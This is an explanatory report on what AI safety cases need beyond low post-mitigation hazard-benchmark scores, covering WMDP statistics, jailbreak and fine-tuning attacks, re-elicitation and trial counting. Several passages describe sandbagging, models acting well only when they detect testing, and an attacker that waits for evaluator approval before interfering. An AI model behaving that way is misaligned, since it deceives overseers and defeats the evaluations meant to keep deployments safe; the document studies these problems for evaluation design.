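# What a Safety Case Needs Beyond a Low Hazard-Benchmark Score: Re-elicitation, Jailbreak Tests and Fine-Tuning Attacks

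## What does it mean to call a model safe after mitigation?

Before releasing a large AI model, developers usually test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for instance by guiding them through making a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks. They can't test this by causing real harm, so they use a hazard benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks meant to approximate the dangerous ability. One example is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related knowledge. If the model scores high, the developer adds safeguards, called mitigations, and runs the test again. The scores before and after safeguards are called the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores. Developers often offer a low post-mitigation score as a reason to release the model. How strong that reason is depends on what they are claiming about the model, and one way to specify the claim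 is to write a safety case.

### The parts of a safety case

The term comes from older engineering industries. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, uses the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a convincing, understandable and valid case that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, work from a shortened version of it. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.)

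According to Buhl and colleagues, energy, petrochemical and transport companies once showed that a system was safe by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly, and safety cases developed as an alternative. In a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. Some safety engineers think the format produces false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works, though practitioners mostly believe it does. It has still spread to AI. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, finds it in the policies of leading developers and in international research agendas.

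Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketch one for an imaginary model. The objective is what the developer has to demonstrate, which in the sketch is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, and the evidence is the material that supports those claims, such as test results, red-team reports, expert consultations and forecasts. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model through an API, which lets them send it requests while the model stays on the developer's machines. The case also allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and tools. If progress exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new safety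 case.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish claims from arguments more sharply. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot do X". An argument is the rule that justifies inferring the claim from a piece of evidence. Published claims are often imprecise. Across the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, claims of the form "no worse than the baseline" frequently had no numerical threshold.

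When a safety case relies on post-mitigation scores, its weak point is usually the argument, meaning the step from the evidence to the claim. A score showing that the model did no better than guessing can be accurate and still not support the claim that the model is safe.

### Inability and safeguards

An inability argument holds that the model is safe because it can't give dangerous help, even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires incapacity "in any realistic setting", including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In its standard version of the argument, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) first works out how users could cause harm if the model had no restrictions, for example because the developer had published it. The red team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't cause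 harm in those ways. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks (trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data), and the model still fails them.

That isn't yet enough. The developer must also show that this kind of training reliably brings out whatever ability is there, that the model won't acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team was about as good as real attackers at thinking up plans. Clymer and colleagues admit that the condition about the red team is hard to justify, since no team will find the best possible software to put around a model. (Other researchers have published a full template of this kind for cyberattacks.)

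A safeguard argument starts from the premise that the model has the dangerous ability. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suppose that the helpful-only version of an assistant, which its developer has trained to answer every request, would give real help to someone planning an attack. They note that this rules out an inability case. The developer instead tries to show that expected harm stays below a threshold while the safeguards are running. The case depends on red-team measurements of how long it takes to get round the safeguards, on the developer correcting course within a set time (a month in the example), and on the safeguards staying in place as long as the model is in use.

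Other papers divide safety arguments into slightly different categories. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds agreement in the literature on three levels of argument: inability, control and alignment. Clymer and colleagues (2024) divide safeguards between control, which covers restrictions on what users and models can do, and trustworthiness, which covers a model's own reliable behaviour, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it should refuse). They list unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, as an example of control rather than inability, even though it sounds more like inability than any other safeguard does.

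A low post-mitigation score supports a safeguard argument rather than an inability argument, because the developer measured the model with its safeguards on, and an inability argument is about the model with them off. The same results usually include direct evidence against inability, since a developer who had seen a low pre-mitigation score would have had little reason to mitigate. The exception would be a mitigation that destroyed the ability itself. This is possible, but it is a further claim about the inside of the model, and rerunning the same benchmark can't establish it, because a model that has lost some knowledge can give the same answers as one that has learned not to show it.

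The two arguments are easy to confuse. Even Lee and colleagues, who set out to clarify the categories, offer a sample argument that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and support it by saying that safety training makes the model refuse disallowed instructions in the scenarios tested. Those refusals are evidence only about the model as shipped, not about what it does after someone modifies it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that simple fine-tuning can often remove safeguards.

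### OpenAI's 2023 rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the two scores part of a release policy. The company committed to rating its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. It would run the same evaluations with and without mitigations, looking for the worst known case each time. For the pre-mitigation rating, it would test base models with tailored prompts and unmitigated versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse. For the post-mitigation rating, it would test the model with safeguards in place. OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below, and would continue to develop only models at "high" or below.

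The "score" in this rule was a risk level that people assigned after looking at a range of evidence, including benchmark percentages. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted customers might be an effective mitigation, but no benchmark run on the model would measure its effect. If the pre-mitigation rating was "high" or above, OpenAI also had to harden its security, because anyone who stole the model could get round the mitigations.

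The document includes an invented scorecard that treats a result obtained with safeguards in place as evidence of what the model is able to do. The imaginary model scores medium on autonomy before mitigation and low afterwards. The stated reason is that it now "can only take discrete actions" when explicitly instructed and fails to chain them together. The scorecard has no place to record whether the safeguards removed the model's ability to chain actions or only stopped the model from using it.

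The rule no longer applies. OpenAI (2025) restated it in February 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit, and replaced it two months later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the low and medium levels and requires two separate reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, including tests on a version that almost never refuses, and the Safeguards Report covers whether the protections are good enough. This fits the distinction between inability and safeguards much better. The framework is also provisional, since OpenAI was rewriting it again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so any case for releasing Astra has to rely on safeguards against cyberattacks.

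### What safeguards change, and who can undo them

Mitigations can change the training data, the model itself or the system around it. Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs around the model. In the 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, an input classifier rejects harmful requests on arrival, and an output classifier reads the request and response together and blocks harmful responses. Their hypothetical developer also checks customers' identities, bans accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to counter new jailbreaks. A good classifier could reduce a benchmark score to almost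 zero without changing the model.

How much any of this is worth depends on what an adversary can access, above all on whether they can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its behaviour.

| Access | What the adversary can change | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | The requests | Every safeguard the developer runs |
| Fine-tuning service, where customers submit data and the developer trains a private copy | The requests and, indirectly, the weights of the copy | Classifiers, account checks and screening of the submitted data; refusals and unlearning may weaken |
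| Open weights, which anyone can download | Everything | Whatever filtering or unlearning survives further training |
| Stolen weights | Everything | The same as for open weights, once the developer's security has failed |

A safety case written for one level of access doesn't carry over to the next. OpenAI treats opening a fine-tuning service or releasing weights as changes that can make its existing reports on a model inapplicable. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that attackers with open weights are on essentially the same footing as the evaluators, so the evaluators' failure to find a dangerous ability is much less reassuring. Theft matters even if a developer never plans to release the weights. They cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. The same post-mitigation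 score might therefore be decent evidence that a model is safe to offer through an API but close to worthless as evidence that its weights are safe to release.

### Four explanations of a low score

If a model scores no better than guessing after mitigation, it may lack the ability, either because it never learned the material or because unlearning erased it. This is the only explanation of the score that would support an inability argument, and it is the hardest to confirm. To test it, evaluators can fine-tune the model on the hazardous subject and compare it with a similar model that never had the knowledge. If both need about the same amount of data and computing time to reach a good score, the first model probably had little knowledge left to recover.

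Alternatively, the mitigation may have suppressed an ability that is still there. Evaluators test for this with a tampering attack, in which they change the model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes as it answers, and check whether the ability returns. If a short round of training on unrelated data restores the score, the knowledge can't have come from that data. When the adversary can only send requests, evaluators use a jailbreak test instead.

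The model may also be sandbagging, which means withholding an ability during a test. The usual way to check is to train the model on correct answers until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply the answers, but they see no way to do it for abilities beyond human ones, because nobody has correct answers to train on. If elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) doesn't overcome sandbagging, OpenAI's 2025 framework falls back on assuming a cautious upper estimate of the true result. A jump in the score after fine-tuning is also ambiguous. The model might have been sandbagging, the mitigation might have been suppressing the ability, or the model might have learned the subject during fine-tuning. Only the amount and kind of training it took can help tell these apart.

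Finally, the test may mismeasure the ability because its questions represent the real task poorly, or because the evaluators gave the model poor prompts and tools. Evaluators can check for this in two ways. Re-elicitation repeats the elicitation after the mitigation, with better prompts, better tools and more computing time. A positive control is a model known to have the ability, which should therefore pass the test. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from an earlier generation of models. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory errors called buffer overflows. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

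The people running any of these probes may find nothing because they weren't skilled enough. AISI says a red team's failed attack counts as evidence only alongside a positive argument that the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

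## How much can a low benchmark score prove on its own?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test models for hazardous knowledge and to evaluate unlearning methods. Developers still use it, and xAI lists it among the biological and chemical tests in its 2026 model card for Grok 4.6. An early version of the paper counted 4,157 questions, but the conference version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

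Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's questions from accounts of how an attacker might use a model. They couldn't publish the dangerous information, so they asked about research that comes before it, neighbouring topics, and components of a cyberweapon that are mainly useful for attack. They also removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. A WMDP score therefore measures knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

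Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan. Developers rely on the first claim after a mitigation, and so do researchers. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, treats lower WMDP accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning. But the first claim is harder to defend, because more right answers than guessing would produce are evidence that the model has the knowledge, while wrong answers are evidence only that it didn't produce the right ones under those conditions.

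A safety case needs more than a low benchmark score. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on ability at all. Whether or not they are right in general, a WMDP score is closer to a lower bound, because the model may have more knowledge than its answers show.

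### The 25% floor

Random guessing gives an average score of 25%, but individual scores vary. In nineteen runs out of twenty, the score would fall between about 22.6% and 27.4% on the 1,273 biology questions, and between about 21% and 29% on the 408 chemistry questions. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75k, so the top of the biology range corresponds to a k of about 3%, or 40 questions. A chance-level score therefore can't rule out that the model can still answer 40 of the biology questions without guessing, and it doesn't show which 40.

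The 25% figure also assumes that a model without the knowledge can only guess at random, but in many WMDP questions the answer options can give away the right choice. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that always choosing the longest option would score 42% on the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273. Independent guessing would have produced about 20 such cases. The paper removed those 405 questions to make a stricter set of 868.

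So a model that lost its hazardous knowledge but kept its test-taking skill should score well above chance, which is 25%. If unlearning lowers the score to 25%, it has probably disrupted more than the knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) gives another reason to think so. Only 46.1% of WMDP's correct cybersecurity answers share even one longish word with the documents that the benchmark provides for unlearning. For biology the figure is 92.9%, though many of the matches are coincidences. Forgetting only those documents shouldn't bring the cybersecurity score down to chance.

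### Refusals, question formats and incoherent answers

If evaluators grade what a model writes, every refusal counts as a wrong answer. A model that would get 80% of the questions right but refuses nine in ten of them would score 8%. A reader who saw only that score could not tell whether the model was unable to answer or refused to. Evaluators can easily fix this by counting refusals separately. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a model called CWM, does this. One of its comparison models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.3% on the biology questions, give or take 1.9 points, and refused 0.6% of them, which is too few to matter.

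A score well below 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test is itself a warning, because a model that doesn't know the answers should still get about 25% by guessing. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Zephyr-7B, after unlearning with a method called RMU. The model's written answers to the biology questions scored 14.3%, but only 36.9% of its replies consisted of one of the four letters, and the rest were counted as wrong. Among the replies in the right format, 38.7% were correct. When the model's answer was instead taken to be the letter it rated most probable, it scored 30.2%.

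The same model thus has three defensible scores on the same questions, two above chance and one far below it. None is close to the 66.5% it scored before unlearning. On the questions it answered in the wrong format, its most probable letter was right about 25% of the time, so the bad formatting wasn't hiding correct answers. Jang and colleagues conclude that bad formatting doesn't generally hide knowledge in unlearned models. But publishing only the 14.3% would have overstated what the unlearning did.

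The choice of grading rule can change a benchmark score substantially. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, put an optimised string of text in front of biology questions to draw out knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Accuracy was 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as the answer, but 26.3% when they graded what the model wrote freely. They don't treat the higher figure as the true one, because the string might have improved the model's choice of letters without recovering any knowledge it could express in words. In another experiment, an unlearning method called NPO appeared to work when they graded letters but appeared to make matters worse when they graded written answers. They recommend reporting results in several formats side by side.

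A model that knows a fact may fail to produce it when the question takes an unfamiliar form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models learned the same facts from plain statements. One had earlier practised answering several forms of request, while the other had seen only statements. Both could complete the statements almost perfectly, with accuracies of 0.995 and 0.997. When the prompt took the form of a list, the model trained only on statements scored zero, even after four times as much training on the facts, so a tester who used only lists would have concluded that it had learned nothing.

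Unlearning can produce a similar gap. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used to unlearn a claim and far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claim. Models also appeared to have forgotten more when tested with true-or-false questions than with multiple-choice ones. A developer that tests with the same wording and format it used for unlearning is therefore likely to overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

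The remaining problem is that incoherent replies can distort the score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) from the National Research Council of Canada fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Two of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word. After training on one of these, a set of school science questions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved its accuracy on science questions from 78% to 87%, but it also began to answer harmful requests with single characters. The automated judge couldn't classify these replies reliably and marked many of them unsafe, so the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%.

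In that case the error made the model look more harmful. It could as easily have made the model look safer, because the researchers think a single stray letter should count as safe, and a judge that followed this rule would have reported a very low harm rate. Neither rate would measure what the model knew. The researchers recommend publishing a measure of coherence next to every safety score. They used perplexity, which is roughly how hard the text is for another language model to predict.

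### What a clean run rules out

Even if the evaluators have dealt with all of this, so that every failure to produce harm is a real failure, the finite number of trials limits what they can infer. The mathematics is simplest for tests in which each trial either produces a harmful output or doesn't, such as AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. The best possible result on such a test is a clean run, meaning no harmful outputs.

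If each trial has the same chance p of producing harm, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run over n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 520 this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. Any higher rate would have produced at least one harmful output more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote about it in 1983 for doctors, who tended to take a small trial with no serious side effects as proof that a drug had none.

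A rate of 0.57% is high for help with a weapon, though it would be low for an ordinary product defect. At that rate, someone who made a thousand similar requests would expect between five and six successes. The upper bound also rises when a developer makes several claims at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest correction, which replaces 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n for M categories. A developer that ran 520 clean trials in each of ten categories of harm could say with 95% confidence only that none of the ten rates was above about 1%.

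*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML) turns this into a formal test. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate, then assume the model's true rate is at least that high. They reject the assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. For a threshold of one in a thousand and the usual 5% standard, rejecting the assumption takes 2,995 trials without a success.

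Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose that evaluators check the running total after each trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. This needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

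Requiring zero failures can reject a model that is well below the threshold. For a threshold of 1%, 299 clean trials are enough, but a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants good models to pass reliably has to run more trials and allow for a few failures.

### How far a clean result should move belief

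An upper bound tells the reader which rates are still possible. It doesn't tell them how much more confident they should be that the model is acceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result would be under two hypotheses. Let q1 be the chance that one trial elicits harm if the model is unsafe, and q0 the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. (An acceptable model needn't be perfect, so q0 can be above zero.) The chance of n clean trials is (1 − q1)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − q0)^n for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives

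likelihood ratio = ((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))^n.

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The smaller the ratio, the more the clean result counts in the model's favour. Kaur also expresses the weight of the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds.

Getting no harmful responses from a model on a well-known benchmark of 520 prompts can be weak evidence that the model is safe. If an unsafe model would produce harm once in a thousand prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a harmless response to one prompt is 0.999/0.9995, or about 0.9995, times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one. Over 520 prompts, that ratio falls to 0.9995^520, or about 0.77, which is 0.38 bits of evidence. Someone who initially put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% should now put it at 44%.

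Suppose a skilled red team runs one campaign, adapting its attack as it goes, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is 3.17 bits, and the same person's estimate that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Matching this with the prompts from the first case would take about 4,400 clean trials.

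| Test with no harm found | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, rare harm | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 44% |
| 520 prompts, common harm | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 3.78 | 7% |
| One adaptive campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% |
| Five campaigns that also succeed against most acceptable models | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 2.92 | 12% |

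Kaur chose the campaign rates to illustrate the formula rather than measuring a real red team, but the pattern in the table doesn't depend on the exact values. Benchmarks of ordinary size work well for harms that an unsafe model would produce often, and Kaur thinks critics who dismiss them altogether have overcorrected. But they quickly become weaker evidence as harms get rarer. If an unsafe model would produce a harm less than about 1.4 times in 100,000 prompts, and an acceptable model half as often, a clean run of 100,000 prompts wouldn't halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur doesn't claim that biological or chemical weapons fall in this range, because nobody has good measurements of the rates.

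The last row of the table shows how attack success rates, which red teams often report as a measure of their skill, can mislead. How much a failed attack tells us depends on the gap between q1 and q0. A team that breaks nearly everything it attacks will have high values of both, so its occasional failures carry little information.

Evaluators can also improve a test without making it longer, because the rates depend on the test as well as the model. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will record more events, which can raise a category's rate enough to make a clean result informative. This only helps if unsafe models give borderline answers more often than safe ones.

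Everything so far concerns how often a model produces harmful outputs. An inability argument requires a stronger claim, that the model can't produce them under any form of elicitation. A test run with no harmful outputs is almost no evidence for that claim, because a model that has the ability but very rarely shows it would pass nearly as often as a model without it. But a single harmful output that the evaluators can reproduce nearly proves that the model has the ability.

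### Why q1 needs a positive control

To measure the 0.9 in the campaign example, evaluators have to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability, and record how often they succeed. They can't measure it on the model they are testing because they don't yet know whether that model is unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report this success rate. Without it, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the attackers did poorly.

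A few runs on the control give only a rough estimate of q1. If a red team succeeds in nine campaigns out of ten, its best estimate of q1 is 0.9, but the 95% lower confidence bound is about 0.61. If q0 is 0.1, using 0.61 instead of 0.9 reduces the weight of one failed campaign from 3.17 bits to 1.2. q0 is even harder to estimate, because doing so requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Where evaluators know only that q0 is below some ceiling, they should use the ceiling, which gives a cautious answer.

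The control also has to resemble the target in the right way. For a post-mitigation WMDP score, the obvious control is the same model before mitigation. Its high score shows that the questions can detect knowledge a model displays, but not that they can detect knowledge a model has learned to suppress. Erased and suppressed knowledge would both produce a score near 25%, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1, and making WMDP ten times as long wouldn't change that. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of test, such as an attack on the model's weights. WMDP scores have sometimes recovered after such attacks.

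Sandbagging causes the same problem. If the control performs at its full ability but the target detects the test and deliberately underperforms, the q1 measured on the control will be too high for the target, and the clean result will look like stronger evidence than it is.

### What counts as one trial

The formulas assume that the trials are roughly independent, meaning that if you already knew the model's true rate, knowing the outcome of one trial wouldn't help you predict another. Benchmarks often break this assumption because they tend to contain many variations on each of a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one variation will usually refuse others from the same template.

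Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the harm rate then goes from 0.57% to roughly 2%. (Kaur treats this substitution as an approximation and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly.)

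Repeated responses to the same prompt may not be independent. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn out a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. For one of the four prompts, about half of the samples were bad, so responses to the same prompt clearly resembled each other. The card supports an estimate that about 1.2% of prompts can cause trouble, but it doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

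When a red team adapts its attacks to the model's replies, the whole campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or a new random seed, and carry nothing over from the first. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) applies the same principle to AI agents and robots, counting each complete episode as one trial however many correlated actions it contains.

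The most damaging failure of independence would occur if the model worked out early in an evaluation that it was being tested and decided to behave well for the rest of it. Every later trial would then reflect that one decision, and thousands of clean outputs might provide little more evidence than one.

Even perfectly independent trials support a claim only about the kind of prompt the evaluators sampled. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Nobody has published a large collection of real attackers' requests, so we don't know how closely the benchmarks resemble those.

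### How much evidence a release needs

How small the likelihood ratio must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model minimizes the developer's expected loss only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O).

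Starting from even odds, the clean run of 520 prompts, with a ratio of 0.77, justifies release only if releasing an unsafe model would be no more than 1.3 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Probably no one would accept that limit for any hazard benchmark. The failed campaign, with a ratio of 0.11, would justify release if an unsafe release were up to 9 times as bad as a delay. If a regulator thought it 100 times as bad, and again started from even odds, the ratio would have to be 0.01 or lower. With q0 kept at half of q1, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if an unsafe model would produce harm once in a hundred prompts, and 92,097 if it would do so once in ten thousand.

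Starting at even odds is generous to a model that has needed a mitigation, because its developer has already seen a high score and knows that the ability was there. It may be more sensible to start by assuming that the ability is probably still there. At starting odds of nine to one that it is, the same regulator would need a likelihood ratio of 1/900. One failed campaign of the kind described above divides the odds by nine, so the regulator would need four independent failed campaigns. A reader could reasonably reject the starting odds or the cost ratio, but would have to guess both if the developer didn't publish them.

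### What happens after the test

Singh proves that no number of trials can detect an attacker who waits until the evaluators approve a system before interfering with its inputs or tools. During the test, the system behaves exactly as it would without an attacker. If the evaluators approve untampered systems 95% of the time, and interference raises the rate of harmful events from 1% to 20%, the attacker can expect to cause about 180 additional harmful events in the next 1,000 unchecked uses. A longer or stricter test doesn't change that figure if untampered systems still pass at the same rate.

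In simulations of cooperating robots, Singh's attacker waited for approval and then made the robots' commanded positions come too close together in 34 of 36 episodes. In another experiment, the attacker was a language model that had no direct access to the evaluators' decision. It worked out when to begin attacking from unreliable hints about whether the test was still running.

The proof assumes that approval is permanent and that nobody checks afterwards. Singh also tested a monitor that kept running after approval and could withdraw that approval. When the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

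## Can the model do more than the test drew out of it?

An evaluator can calculate how much a run of failures proves, but the result applies only to the prompts, tools and computing time the model had. If a badly worded prompt caused the failures, more trials with it will repeat them. Elicitation is meant to remove such failures. Evaluators have to repeat it after a mitigation, because a prompt that suited the original model may not suit the altered one. A fair comparison of scores before and after the mitigation requires equal elicitation effort on both versions, even if they end up with different prompts.

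### From a first prompt to a final score

To elicit a dangerous ability, evaluators normally start with a helpful-only model, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. They check that the model follows instructions and uses its tools properly, and train it a little if it doesn't. They let it reason in writing before it answers. For longer tasks, they also give it a command line and a way to track its progress. Then they run it on practice tasks, read the transcripts of its failures and find the cause of each one.

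Some failures have little to do with ability. The software around the model may have cut off half the instructions, or the model may have submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A bug fix or a little training removes such failures, and the same fix works on almost any task. Other failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious remedy. Some habits also help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the model's budget before it finishes.

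This sorting determines how the evaluators treat failures in the real test. If a failure is easily fixed, they fix it and rerun the task, or simply count the task as a success. They let a real failure stand, as long as they honestly tried to overcome failures of that kind during practice. They can treat the habits either way, but they have to decide which during practice.

Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop practising. They could reasonably stop once they have fixed all the easy failures and dealt with the five most important causes of the rest, if new kinds of failure are appearing by then. Setting the rule in advance prevents them from stopping as soon as the score is conveniently low. The failure categories come from evaluators' experience rather than from experiments, so two teams could sort the same failure differently, but an outsider can check the sorting by reading the failed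 runs.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* applies some of the discipline of an ordinary experiment to elicitation. Researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot and report which techniques helped and which didn't. They also consider which attackers they are imitating, because a group that can run several copies of a model, each criticising the others' work, may get much more out of it than an amateur using a chat window.

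In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators. The network is made up of government institutes, and its ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. *Best Practice* recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no questions in common. Evaluators try things out by hand on two to five questions, tune prompts and settings on 70–80% of the benchmark, and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. The network calls tuning on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

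The split makes the final score less precise. A final set with 20% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would have about 255, and a model guessing at random could easily score anywhere from 20% to 30% on it. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that large benchmarks don't need such a large tuning set, so a smaller one seems right here. Its advice doesn't cover tests of safeguards or of agents (models that work through long tasks using tools), so a developer making a case about cyberattacks needs other guidance for some of its most important tests.

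### What more computing time reveals

AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. More recent studies focus on how long evaluators let the model work, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, conducted with the security company Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyberattacks.

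AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) extended this to several other fields and measured the effect. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

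A fixed token budget stops the model on the longest tasks first, because those need the most tokens. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, and millions on an hour-long task. AISI estimates that one simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours. No model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a developer who tested with a few million would have recorded a failure for every model.

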